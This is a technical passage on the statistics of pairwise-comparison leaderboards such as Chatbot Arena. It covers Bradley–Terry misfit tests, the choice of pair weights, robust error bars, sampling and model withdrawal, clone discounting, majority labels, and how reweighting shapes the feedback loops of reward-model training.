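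When a leaderboard withdraws a model, models added later are never compared with it, so the comparison graph becomes sparser. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Chatbot Arena had silently withdrawn 205 of 243 public models, while its code listed only 47 as retired. They also simulated 2,000 battles between seven models. The fit recovered the true ranking when the comparison graph was dense, but misplaced four models when it was sparse. They generated the votes from fixed skill ratings through a logistic curve, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, so the errors came from missing comparisons rather than from misfit.

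Where the graph has triangles, their log-odds give a first look at additivity. If users have compared every pair, it is enough to check the triangles that contain one chosen candidate, such as the model with the most votes. For 100 models that means 4,851 triangles instead of 161,700. The sum of the log-odds around a triangle has a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{\sum \frac{1}{N_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})}},$$

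where $N_{ij}$ is the number of votes on a pair and the sum runs over the triangle's three pairs. In the test case the log-odds sum to 1.99 with a standard error of 0.13, which leaves no doubt. With 100 votes on each of three nearly even pairs, the standard error would be 0.35, and only a large inconsistency would stand out.

### Test the fit, then estimate the size of the misfit

If every compared pair has at least a few dozen votes, a single statistic can test all the loops together. Writing $\hat p_{ij}$ for the observed share of votes for $i$, it is

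$$G^2 = 2\sum_{i<j} N_{ij}\,D(\hat p_{ij}\,\|\,\sigma_{ij}).$$

If the model holds and the votes are independent, $G^2$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with mean $K$. If the model does not hold, $G^2$ exceeds $K$ on average by about $2N$ times the average divergence that remains under the best-fitting scores. The test case has one loop, so $K = 1$ and a value above 3.8 would be significant at the 5% level; the expected value is about 300.

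Because the excess grows with the number of votes, a rejection says nothing about the size of the misfit. With one loop, the misfit of 0.039 nats that the 100 annotators produce under equal weights becomes significant after about 50 votes. A misfit ten thousand times smaller becomes significant after 500,000. A better number to report is

$$\frac{G^2 - K}{2N},$$

which estimates the average misfit per vote in nats. For the test case it is about 0.021. If some people vote many times, their votes are not independent, and both numbers come out too high.

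In most games, most players never meet each other, so $G^2$ is unusable. Tang and colleagues instead use a likelihood-ratio test. They split the matches at random into two halves and use the first half to construct two extra features for each match in the second. They then fit the second half twice, once with ordinary scores and once with the features added. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the features should improve the fit only by chance. They compare the test statistic, twice the gain in log-likelihood, with a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, scaled up by a factor of 1.25 as a precaution because there are many scores.

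They rejected the model on all eight datasets. The last column gives the correlation between opponents' scores.

| Dataset | Players | Games per player | Test statistic | p-value | Correlation between opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renju | 5,000 | 50 | 150 | < 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.36 |
| Online chess | 185,000 | 125 | 2,020 | < 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.40 |
| Tennis | 7,000 | 53 | 37 | < 10⁻⁴ | 0.19 |
| Scrabble | 15,000 | 201 | 142 | < 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.57 |
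| StarCraft | 22,000 | 39 | 776 | < 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.46 |
| Go | 426,000 | 60 | 193,411 | < 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.29 |
| Chatbot Arena | 129 | 23,157 | 73 | 0.001 | 0.37 |
| Hearthstone | 27 | 4,626 | 49 | < 10⁻⁴ | −0.07 |

The first six rejections are weaker evidence than they look. The features for these datasets were the two players' scores from the first half, $t_i$ and $t_j$. The difference $t_i - t_j$ adds nothing, because the fitted scores absorb it. The sum $t_i + t_j$ is the same whichever player is listed first. Since Tang and colleagues randomised that order to remove any first-move advantage, the sum cannot help to predict the winner, whether or not the Bradley–Terry model holds. An exact fit would therefore rarely reject the model. The huge test statistics probably have another cause, such as players who won or lost all their games in the second half. These players' scores have no finite estimate,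 so if the fitting routine stops early, a useless feature can appear to improve the fit. The same features did not lead to rejection in the two densest datasets, where such players are rare.

For Chatbot Arena and Hearthstone, Tang and colleagues used features that can detect misfit. They gave each model two numbers, $u$ and $v$, and trained them on the first half so that $u_i v_j - u_j v_i$ predicted the log-odds. This expression can represent cycles, which ordinary scores cannot. Adding its two terms as features improved the fit to the Arena votes, with a reported p-value of 0.001. (A statistic of 73 would imply a far smaller p-value, around 10⁻¹³, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint. Either one rejects the model.)

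The improvement was only 0.00005 nats per vote, because the statistic of 73 was computed on half of the dataset's 1.49 million votes. This is equivalent to correcting an error of about half a percentage point in the predicted win probability for an evenly matched pair. The true misfit may be larger, because these features capture only one pattern of it, and it may be concentrated in a few pairs.

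Tang and colleagues also ran a version of the test that allows for matchmaking based on earlier results. It uses each player's Elo rating just before the game as a feature, and it rejected the Bradley–Terry model on all eight datasets for at least one of two step sizes. But Elo ratings follow changes over time, so they can improve predictions even if the model holds exactly at every moment. A rejection could therefore reflect inconsistent preferences, changing skill or, on a leaderboard, changing prompts.

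*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about where the misfit lies. In 1.8 million Arena votes, those between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predict. The factor was 1.26 for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. Bakshi and colleagues attribute this to users judging nearly identical answers on the few details that differ. If the factor of 1.37 applies to log-odds, a new version that the scores expect to win 60% of votes against its predecessor actually wins about 64%. More comparisons between the two versions would then widen the gap between their scores, and could move either of them past a third model in the ranking.

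On Chatbot Arena, strong models tended to meet other strong models, partly by design. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that the site concentrated votes on models of similar strength because those pairs are the hardest to separate. When a dataset has both uneven sampling and misfit, the next step is to measure how much the ranking depends on how the pairs are weighted.

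### Refit with other weights

To give a pair the weight $w_{ij}$, count each of its votes $w_{ij}/N_{ij}$ times and maximise the likelihood as usual. This leaves the observed preference shares unchanged, so any change in the order comes from the weights alone. Four fits make a reasonable start:

- the votes as collected
- equal weight on every compared pair
- product weights $q_i q_j$, with $q$ concentrated on the candidates that matter most to the reader, such as currently available models
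- the mix of pairs from a different period, such as the most recent month

The next step is to list every pair of candidates whose order differs between any two fits. Anyone can do this for Arena with the ranking package and the vote data that LMArena has released.

Equal weighting counts a pair with 4 votes as heavily as a pair with 4,000, so some changes of order will be noise. One remedy is to drop pairs with fewer than a minimum number of votes from every fit, provided the graph stays connected. For a particular reversal, resampling the votes within each pair and refitting under both sets of weights shows how much the two score differences vary. If both differences keep their signs in nearly every resample, noise doesn't explain the reversal.

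A few fits can miss a set of weights that would change the order. The tests by opponent and by path cover all sets of weights, but they also have to allow for noise. The test by opponent compares $\hat p_{ik}$ with $\hat p_{jk}$ for each opponent $k$. On a leaderboard of 100 models, two equally good models $i$ and $j$ have 98 other opponents. At a one-sided 2.5% level, $j$ would appear significantly better than $i$ against two or three of them by chance, so the threshold has to be stricter.

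The test by path uses the sum of the observed log-odds along each path, with the standard error calculated by the same formula as for triangles. Standard shortest-path software is unreliable for finding the most negative path, because whenever the model fails, the log-odds around some loop have a negative sum in one direction, and an algorithm could lower the total forever by going around it. In practice, one can check the paths with one or two intermediate stops. With 100 models, there are 98 paths with one stop between any two models and 9,506 with two.

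In the test case, A beats B directly by 7 standard errors, but B does better than A against C by 16 standard errors. The sum along the path from A through C to B is −1.79, with a standard error of 0.12. The order of A and B therefore depends on the weights, and collecting more votes would only make this more certain.

If a dataset passes these tests, the conclusion covers only the pairs in it, as Tang and colleagues' chain of five players showed.

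### Error bars that allow for misfit

The usual standard errors assume that the model is true. The correction that Peter Huber and Halbert White developed, known as the sandwich formula, drops this assumption. For $N$ votes the estimated covariance matrix of the scores is

$$\frac{1}{N}\,H^{+} J\, H^{+}.$$

As before, $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which measures how tightly the data constrain the scores. $J$ is the covariance matrix of the gradient from a single vote, which measures how much the votes actually vary. The name comes from the position of $J$ between two copies of $H^{+}$. For a single pair, $H$ contains the variance the model predicts, $\sigma_{ij}(1-\sigma_{ij})$, while $J$ contains the true average squared error, $p_{ij}(1-p_{ij}) + (p_{ij}-\sigma_{ij})^2$. If the model is right, the two matrices are equal and the formula reduces to the usual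 $H^{+}/N$.

The correction can be small even when the misfit determines the ranking. In the test case, both formulas give A's lead over B a standard error of 0.027, because the votes on A against C vary more than the model predicts and those on B against C vary less, so the differences mostly cancel. The correction may need to be larger if the same people vote repeatedly, since the basic formula treats every vote as independent. In that case, one should sum each person's gradients before computing $J$.

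Chiang and colleagues adopted the sandwich formula for Chatbot Arena after comparing it in simulations with the bootstrap, which refits the scores to many random resamples of the votes. Both methods gave valid intervals, but the sandwich intervals were smaller in large samples. Chiang and colleagues also weighted each vote by the inverse of its pair's sampling probability, so that the scores would estimate the projection that weights every pair equally.

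The choice of weights matters much more than the choice of error formula, as two fits to the same 7,000 votes show.

| Fit | A's lead over B | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes as collected | 0.07 | 0.027 | 0.02 to 0.13 |
| Votes reweighted so that each pair counts equally | −0.29 | 0.035 | −0.36 to −0.22 |

Both calculations are correct, and both intervals exclude zero, but they put different candidates first. The weights determine the target, which is the projection under those weights, and the interval describes the noise around it. The bootstrap behaves the same way, because about five sevenths of the votes in every resample are between A and B, as in the original data.

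The same limit applies to the rank spread that Arena publishes beside each model's rank. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own, and Arena calculates the worst possible rank similarly. A narrow spread therefore means that more votes of the same kind would probably not move the model far.

Arena states in its current policy that its scores remain "unbiased" however it sets the sampling probabilities, because the fit reweights the votes. Reweighting can keep the scores unbiased for a fixed set of models and a fixed target, as long as every pair has some chance of being sampled. But there are no votes to reweight between a new model and one that has already left, and a target that averages over all pairs changes whenever the set of models does.

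### How few votes can change the leader

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal changes the top of a leaderboard. Trying every subset would be impossible, so they used calculus to estimate the effect of removing each vote, much like the earlier formula for adding weight to a pair. They then removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores exactly. The refit confirms every change they report, but the method may miss smaller sets that would also change the top of the leaderboard.

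On a Chatbot Arena dataset, removing 2 of 57,477 votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. Both votes were losses to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have a large influence because a vote's effect is proportional to the Bradley–Terry model's error in predicting it, which is close to 1 for a surprising loss but 0.5 for a loss to an equally rated model.

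| Leaderboard | Votes removed to change the leader | Total votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

The Chatbot Arena result mainly shows that the top two models were tied. Huang and colleagues also deleted 1% of the votes at random, and the leader changed in 23% of trials. Random deletion on that scale typically moves a score difference by about a tenth of its standard error, so the gap between the two models must have been smaller than that for the order to reverse so often. Such a tie can occur even if the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly.

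Rankings that treat models with overlapping intervals as tied were less fragile, but changing the group in first place still took only 29 votes on Chatbot Arena and 160 on Webdev Arena. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses expert annotators and carefully designed questions. But MT-bench also compares only six models, and they find that wider score gaps make an order harder to reverse, so vote quality may not be the main reason.

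Removing hand-picked votes differs from reweighting pairs because it selects votes by their outcome and so changes the observed preference shares, which reweighting leaves unchanged. A ranking can pass one test and fail the other. In the test case, reweighting reverses the order of A and B even with unlimited votes, when removing a small handful of votes could not.

### Uneven sampling and withdrawn models

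Singh and colleagues studied how Chatbot Arena chose its pairs, using data on about 2 million battles from January 2024 to April 2025. On some days, models from OpenAI or Google received up to 34% of the sampling, about ten times the highest rate for the Allen Institute for AI. The team discloses that several members worked at Cohere, which had submitted its own models to the site.

They also simulated what happens when a model leaves while the mix of prompts is changing. Four models, A to D, competed on two types of task, and their win rates depended on the type. For example, B beat D 90% of the time on the first type but only 20% on the second. The prompts came mostly from the first type in one phase and mostly from the second in the next. When D left after the first phase, B and C ranked higher at the end, and A ranked lower, than when all four stayed.

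Withdrawal has this effect because D's results come only from the old prompts, while the other models' results average over old and new ones. The pairwise probabilities therefore describe different mixtures of tasks, so their log-odds need not be additive across pairs, even if each task separately fits the Bradley–Terry model. Singh and colleagues chose the win rates to illustrate the problem, so the simulation doesn't show how much real withdrawals changed models' scores.

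In its reply, Arena disputed several other claims. It said open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard's data, not 8.8%. The current version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 29.7% for open-weight models and 8.9% for fully open-source ones. These total 38.6%, so the remaining disagreement is small. Arena confirmed that it samples the best models more often, whichever company made them, to improve users' experience. It also promised to mark retired models clearly, and according to its current policy, a public list records all of them. None of its listed corrections concerned the simulations of withdrawn models.

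The mix of prompts has continued to change. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from battles that start inside ordinary chats with a single model. It reported that these battles have longer, harder prompts and more coding, and that adding earlier votes of this kind, from March onward, might shift scores slightly. Models retired before March have no such votes. Anyone refitting the data can check whether this matters by fitting the two kinds of vote separately, using only models that have both, and comparing the rankings.

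## Choosing the weights before fitting

Refitting under several sets of weights shows whether a ranking depends on them, but anyone who publishes a single ranking still has to pick one set. If the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, that choice determines what the scores estimate. It should come before the results, because someone who has already seen that A leads under one set and B under another can pick the weights that put their favorite first.

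### What each choice estimates

Most people who fit scores leave the weights as collected. Pukdee and colleagues proved that the fit then minimizes the average error over pairs, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it. This is the right target for predicting further votes from the same process, and it uses all the votes without down-weighting any. For almost any other purpose it is an odd choice, because a burst of votes in the week a model launches can change the order of two other models.

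Giving every pair equal weight stops the ranking from depending on how many votes each pair happened to receive. The ranking then follows each candidate's average win rate against all the others, which is easy to explain and reproduce. However, it now depends on which candidates are included. An obsolete model counts as much as a current one, and if a developer enters five versions of a model, all five count as separate opponents in every other candidate's average.

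A fixed reference pool avoids most of this. The organizer chooses some candidates and a distribution $q$ over them, fits their scores under product sampling, and then holds those scores fixed. Each newcomer $k$ gets the score that solves

$$\sum_{j \in \text{pool}} q_j\,p_{kj} = \sum_{j \in \text{pool}} q_j\,\sigma(r_k - r_j).$$

With a fixed pool of opponents, a new candidate can't reorder the others, because it never serves as an opponent. But someone has to choose the pool, and it becomes less informative as new candidates get stronger. Once they beat it 95% of the time, each vote gives only about a fifth as much information about a score as a vote on an evenly matched pair.

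Weighting by use sets $q_i$ to the share of real traffic that candidate $i$ receives or, for responses, to how often a language model produces them. This keeps errors small for the candidates or responses people see most often. However, changes in usage can then change the ranking even if nobody's opinion of any answer has changed. For example, a price cut that draws users away from C could reverse the order of A and B.

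The remaining option is to discount near-duplicates, so that ten paraphrases of one answer together count about as much as one answer.

Every option except the weights as collected makes $w_{ij}$ proportional to $q_i q_j$, so the ranking follows the Borda scores under $q$. These options differ only in $q$, which determines the typical opponent. The options for the 100 annotators are as follows (the usage shares and the discount are made up for illustration).

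| Choice of weights | Opponent shares of A, B, C | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|
| As collected, with 70% of votes on A–B and 15% on each other pair | none | 0.07 |
| All pairs equal | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | −0.29 |
| Reference pool of A and B | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.20 |
| Usage shares | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | −0.57 |
| Discount, treating A and C as similar | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.06 |

*Approximate Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) points out that the Borda order generalizes the Bradley–Terry order, so specifying a $q$ does not change the ranking if the model is right.

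### Correcting for uneven sampling

The mix of pairs in the data may not match the chosen target. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by dividing each comparison's loss by $P_{ij}$, the probability that the collector samples that pair. Pairs appear in proportion to $P_{ij}$ on average, so the division cancels the sampling probability and every pair counts equally. For a target with weights $t_{ij}$, each comparison gets weight $v = t_{ij}/P_{ij}$.

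Suppose a collector gathers 10,000 votes from the population in the running example, with 70% of the votes comparing A with B and 15% comparing each pair that includes C.

| Pair | Votes | Result | Weight per vote | Weighted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 7,000 | 3,850 to 3,150 | 1.43 | 5,500 to 4,500 |
| A–C | 1,500 | 900 to 600 | 6.67 | 6,000 to 4,000 |
| B–C | 1,500 | 1,350 to 150 | 6.67 | 9,000 to 1,000 |

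Without weights, A has 4,750 wins to B's 4,500, and the fit puts A ahead by 0.07. With weights, B has 13,500 weighted wins to A's 11,500, and the fit restores B's earlier lead of 0.29. Each vote for B over C counts 4.7 times as much as a vote for A over B.

Relying heavily on a few votes makes the result noisier. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size,

$$\frac{\left(\sum v\right)^2}{\sum v^2},$$

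where the sums run over all comparisons. Here it is about 6,100, so the reweighted data are worth roughly 6,100 equally weighted votes. The number is only a rough guide, because it ignores which votes matter for which question. The gap between A and B has a standard error of 0.029, slightly better than the 0.030 from 10,000 evenly spread votes, since most of the votes bear directly on that gap. The gap between A and C does worse than the formula suggests, at 0.047 instead of 0.033.

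On a large leaderboard, weighting all pairs equally can greatly reduce the effective sample size. If half of the pairs receive 99% of the votes and the other half share the remaining 1%, the effective sample size falls to 4% of the number of votes. Capping the largest weights reduces the noise but also moves the target partway back toward the one set by the original vote counts.

A pair that nobody compared has $P_{ij} = 0$, so no choice of weights can include it in the fit. Software usually drops such pairs without warning, so "all pairs equal" means "all compared pairs equal". If nobody had compared B with C in the example, A would lead B by 0.20 under any weights on the other two pairs, and the fit would predict that 55% prefer B to C when 90% do. The only solutions are to collect the missing votes, choose a target that does not need them, or rely on a model to estimate the missing preference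 probability.

The sampling probability may also depend on the prompt. If a site shows C mainly on coding questions, the votes on C reflect coders' preferences, and dividing by C's overall frequency doesn't fix that. Frauen and colleagues define the selection probability separately for each prompt. They assume that every pair has some chance of selection on every kind of prompt, and that, given the prompt, selection does not depend on how the vote would have gone. The first assumption fails if new kinds of prompts appear after a model is withdrawn, because pairs that include the model can't be selected for them.

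### Chatbot Arena's target

Chiang and colleagues defined the scores they wanted before describing how to estimate them. The scores were a function of a joint distribution over pairs and votes, with the distribution over pairs uniform by default. Their data in January 2024 had about 243,000 votes on 50 models, an average of roughly 200 for each of the 1,225 possible pairs, but the votes were unevenly spread. They used inverse-probability weighting to estimate the scores under the uniform distribution. They also required every pair's probability of being sampled to stay above some positive number.

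Arena still reweights battles, and in July 2025 it announced an improved scheme that weights them in inverse proportion to how often they appear. It said it did this because new models start with few votes and retired ones can't collect more. It also said that the scheme widens confidence intervals and produces more ties, especially where models have few votes, as in the vision rankings.

In August 2025, Arena explained that its fit includes battles against models no longer shown on the leaderboard, because these battles provide information about the remaining models and reduce the variance of their scores. That is a good argument if the Bradley–Terry model holds. If it doesn't, the hidden models help define the typical opponent against which the others are scored, so including them can change the order of the displayed models as well as the variance.

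Arena's comparison graph also has a gap, because its policy of April 2026 requires at least one publicly available model in every battle. Two unreleased models therefore never meet, and a developer who tests several private variants can rank them only through their results against public models. Arena lists a public model once its rating has stabilized, after at least 1,000 votes. Spread over 100 opponents, that is an average of ten votes per pair, so estimating a uniform target relies heavily on very small samples.

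### When earlier votes choose the next pair

Many ranking systems use the votes so far to decide which pair to show next. If the Bradley–Terry model is right, this is efficient, because a vote on an evenly matched pair carries nearly three times as much information about the score difference as a vote on a pair that splits 90 to 10.

Chiang and colleagues used a rule of this type. Each pair's chance of selection is proportional to how much one more vote would shrink its confidence interval,

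$$P_t(a) \propto \sqrt{\frac{s_a^2}{n_a}} - \sqrt{\frac{s_a^2}{n_a + 1}},$$

where $n_a$ is the number of votes on pair $a$ so far and $s_a^2$ is an estimated variance. Between two pairs with the same variance, one with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to come up as one with 400, so no pair goes without votes for long.

If the model is wrong and nobody corrects for the selection of pairs, what the scores estimate depends on the algorithm that collects the votes. Suppose a site ranks the three candidates of the running example and stops once the leader is clear. After 1,000 evenly spread votes, B typically leads A by 0.29, about three standard errors, so the site would stop there. Another site might keep sampling the closest pair, A against B. As the share of those votes grows, B's lead disappears and A moves ahead. The two sites asked the same population the same questions but disagree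 about the winner because their stopping and sampling rules differ.

In the earlier cycle of three 60% majorities (A over B, B over C, C over A), the first votes can determine which ranking persists. Suppose a site spends 40% of its votes on each pair of neighbours in the current ranking and 20% on the first against the last. If chance first produces the order A, B, C, the site collects too few votes on C against A, the only majority that contradicts this order, and the fit keeps returning A, B, C. The orders B, C, A and C, A, B would persist in the same way if either came first. In all three cases, the scores will look stable and the intervals will shrink.

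One remedy is to record with each vote the probability that its pair was selected, and to weight the vote by the inverse of that probability. This restores a fixed target, but if an algorithm rarely selects some pairs, their few votes get very large weights, which can cancel the algorithm's efficiency gain.

Another is to let the algorithm choose which candidate to test but draw the opponent at random from a fixed distribution. A candidate's Borda score is then a plain average of its results, however often the algorithm tests it. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (2016) studies adaptive ranking by Borda scores without assuming any model of the preference probabilities. It finds that assuming a model such as Bradley–Terry can reduce the number of comparisons by at most a logarithmic factor and can make the method significantly less robust,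 which seems a poor trade for a public ranking. Frauen and colleagues derive rules for collecting votes that make the confidence intervals for their own fixed target as narrow as a budget allows.

### Weights that discount near-duplicates

With responses, equal weighting rewards whichever answer happens to have the most paraphrases. Procaccia and colleagues propose a weighted likelihood that counts each response by how much of the space of possible responses it represents. They place every response at a point in a space $S$, such as a region of a text embedding. The weight $u(y)$ of a response is the share of $S$ that lies closer to $y$ than to any other response in the data, with ties split evenly. The fit then minimizes

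$$-\sum_{y,\,y'} u(y)\,u(y')\,p(y \succ y')\,\ln \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y u(y)\,r(y)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of a small penalty on large scores.

Their worked example puts three responses at the corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) of a unit square. Each response's weight is the area of the region nearest to it, which gives 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth response at (0.9,1), close to the one at (1,1), barely changes the weights at (0,0) and (1,0), which become 0.34 and 0.24. The weight at (1,1) drops to 0.025 and the new response gets 0.395, so the two together have 0.42, not far from the 0.375 that (1,1) had before. The split is uneven, but this matters little because annotators who value similar responses similarly give both nearly the same results.

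That continuity of preferences is the main assumption behind their theorem that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones. In the earlier example, two copies of C put B ahead of A. Under the weighted fit, exact copies would share a single weight, so A would stay ahead however many copies there were. In the experiment with descriptions of Paris, near-copies changed which topic scored highest under the standard fit, but average scores under the weighted fit stayed about the same.

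The method also has a clear target. Procaccia and colleagues show that its ranking follows the average win rate weighted by $u$, and that its loss approximates the loss over the whole space $S$, with the nearest observed response standing in for each unseen one. The typical opponent is therefore a point drawn uniformly from $S$. In the Paris experiment, $S$ was a unit cube in the embedding space, which has no particular connection to what people write or want to read. (Other choices of $S$ gave similar results there.)

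Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee holds only relative to the chosen embedding, metric and reference space. These choices can change the ranking. Suppose an embedding places the responses of the running example on a line from 0 to 1, with B at 0.2, A at 0.8 and C at 1. The weights are then 0.5 for B, 0.4 for A and 0.1 for C, and A ranks first. An embedding that spaces the three evenly, at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, gives each a weight of 1/3, and B ranks first. Neither embedding is obviously wrong. An embedding may also place two medical answers that differ only in a dose very close together, even though annotators have good reason to treat them differently.

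The theory also assumes enough votes to know every pair's preference probability, but in reward-model data a response may appear in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses into clusters and comparing the clusters, but this again requires deciding what counts as similar.

### Majority labels

Some developers collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's choice before fitting, treating the minority as noise. This changes the ranking rule even if the weights stay the same. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments discard minority votes in this way, and that doing so replaces the Borda order with Copeland's rule, which ranks candidates by how many majority contests they win.

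The reason is short. Majority labels turn every preference probability above 1/2 into 1 and every one below 1/2 into 0. With equal weights, the fit ranks by total win probability, and that total is now a count of contests won. For the 100 annotators, A wins two contests, B wins one and C none, so A comes first instead of B. In the colour example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, blue likewise replaces red at the top, because three of the five people prefer blue to each other colour. (A candidate that wins every contest has no finite maximum likelihood score, so the fit needs a penalty on large scores.)

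An advantage of majority labels is that a Condorcet winner ranks first under any product sampling that covers all the candidates. If the majorities form a consistent ranking, the labels satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, so any such sampling also preserves the whole order. Arbitrary weights can still change that order, and if the majorities form a cycle, the order again depends on the weights.

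The drawback is that a 51% majority counts the same as a unanimous one. Three annotators switching from B to A can reverse the result of a nearly even pair, while thirty switching on a lopsided pair may change nothing. Adding a copy of an item can also still change the ranking. In the three-way cycle, a copy of C gives B a second win and moves it into first place.

How close the fit comes to Copeland's rule depends on how many people judge each pair. If a single annotator labels each pair, the majority is one vote, and repeated sampling gives back the original preference probabilities. As panels grow, the probability that a majority prefers a given item moves toward 0 or 1, but slowly. In the running example, with panels drawn at random from the population and equal weights on the pairs, B still ranks first with nine annotators per pair, while A ranks first with eleven.

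Siththaranjan and colleagues show in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that Copeland scores depend only on the preference probabilities of the pairs, so one can also compute them from estimated vote shares without discarding the shares. For reward models, Ge and colleagues prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that fitting majority preferences can restore agreement with a consistent majority ranking. But they also prove that when the score is a weighted sum of features, every rule that depends only on majorities sometimes fails to respect a unanimous preference.

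### What to report beside a ranking

A reader can't tell what a ranking estimates without knowing the candidate pool, the pair weights and the annotator population.

The description of the pool should include any candidates that were in the fit but not in the published list, and any rule for merging or discounting duplicates. For the weights, it is most useful to publish the target weights and the number of votes on each pair, so that readers can compute the effective sample size and see which pairs nobody compared. This information should also include any step that replaced votes with majority labels and, if an algorithm chose the pairs, its selection probabilities.

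The annotator population is harder to specify. Chiang and colleagues' data came from about 90,000 users, who wrote 77% of their conversations in English, and users who voted more often had more weight. Arena also limits how many votes it keeps from the most frequently repeated prompts. It strengthened this filter in July 2025, and the filter removes about 10% of all votes. In September 2025, Arena also began excluding votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. Both filters may well improve the data, but they also change which users' preferences the scores summarize, and on which prompts.

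The date of a ranking matters for the same reason. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes Arena's voters as a large and changing public, and notes that the site changes its sampling weights as models are added and removed. Rankings from different months may therefore differ in all three respects, even for models that have not changed.

For the running example, a short note would be adequate if it included the three candidates, the 10,000 votes from one population (70% of them comparing A with B), the adjustment of weights so that each pair counts equally, the effective sample size of 6,100, and B's lead over A of 0.29. It should also include A's lead of 0.07 without the adjustment, and the fact that 55% of annotators prefer A when shown only those two.

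## What changes when the scores train a language model

A leaderboard reports the fitted scores directly, but reinforcement learning from human feedback uses them to train a language model. Developers fit a reward model to comparisons, then adjust the language model until it produces higher-scoring responses. The size of a score gap then matters as well as its sign, because it determines how much more often the language model gives one response than another. A language model usually writes the responses that annotators compare, so training it changes how often each pair is sampled for the next fit.

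The usual training objective rewards high scores and penalizes drift from a starting model, called the reference. If $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the language model gives response $y$, developers maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. As Halpern and colleagues explain, a language model that can represent any distribution over responses has the exact solution

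$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}.$$

When the 100 annotators compare all three pairs equally often, B's score is 0.29 higher than A's. That gap is modest on a leaderboard, but training a language model on these scores with $\tau = 0.1$ multiplies B's probability relative to A's by more than 18.

### Each round of training sets the next round's weights

Suppose a language model starts out giving A, B and C equally often, and the developer draws both responses in each pair from it. The first fit uses equal weights and puts B first. The developer trains the language model on these scores with $\tau = 0.5$, draws new pairs from the trained model, and has the same annotators compare them. Each later round of training uses the newest scores and the original reference model.

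| Round | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | A's lead in the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.29 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

The first round of training makes C rare. Since B ranks above A only when C makes up more than 1/7 of the draws, the second fit puts A first, and A stays first in later rounds. The language model answers B 61% of the time after one round, but answers A 55% of the time after a second round with newly collected comparisons. If the developer instead pools equal numbers of comparisons from the first two rounds, B stays narrowly ahead.

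Here the loop happens to end with the Condorcet winner on top. If the preferences form a cycle, the loop may not settle. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) analyze such loops for a related method, identity preference optimization (IPO). IPO replaces the Bradley–Terry score with the response's average win probability against the sampled opponents, multiplied by a strength $b$. A fraction $s$ of the compared responses comes from the current language model, and the rest come from a fixed source. Another setting, $\alpha$, controls how closely the reference follows the current model, from 0 (never updated) to 1 (replaced every round).

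For three responses in a cycle with majorities of $1/2 + a$, and with a uniform original reference and fixed source, they prove that the even split is unstable if

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{(a\,b\,s)^2}{3} > 1.$$

The language model then keeps shifting between the three responses. If the developer replaces the reference every round and some responses come from the current model, this happens however small $b$ is.

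A similar condition holds for Bradley–Terry scores. The logistic curve has a slope of 1/4 at an even split, so near a tie the score gap is four times the gap in average win probability, and $b$ corresponds to $4/\tau$. With a fixed reference and all pairs drawn from the current model, the loop does not settle if preferences form a cycle of 60% majorities and $\tau$ is below about 0.23.

Chen and colleagues also prove that the loop settles for any preferences if the updates are weak enough and the reference stays close enough to the original. When preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, the order of the responses is preserved, but the language model may settle on producing mostly the top one. If the developer replaces the reference every round, the probability of that response approaches 1. The other responses then almost never appear in new pairs, so later data contain almost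 no information about them.

To test this on less tidy preferences, they simulated the loop on preferences derived from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings of responses on several attributes. For each pair among four responses to a prompt, they picked an attribute at random and converted the difference in ratings into a preference probability. This gave 118 cyclic sets of preferences and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. Over 3,000 simulated rounds, a higher $\alpha$ or $bs$ increased the average size of the oscillations in the cyclic sets and made the final distributions in the strongly transitive sets more concentrated. The random choice of attribute creates some of the cycles, and they trained no language model, so the results illustrate the mechanism but don't show how often it occurs in practice.

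### Direct preference optimization has the same dependence

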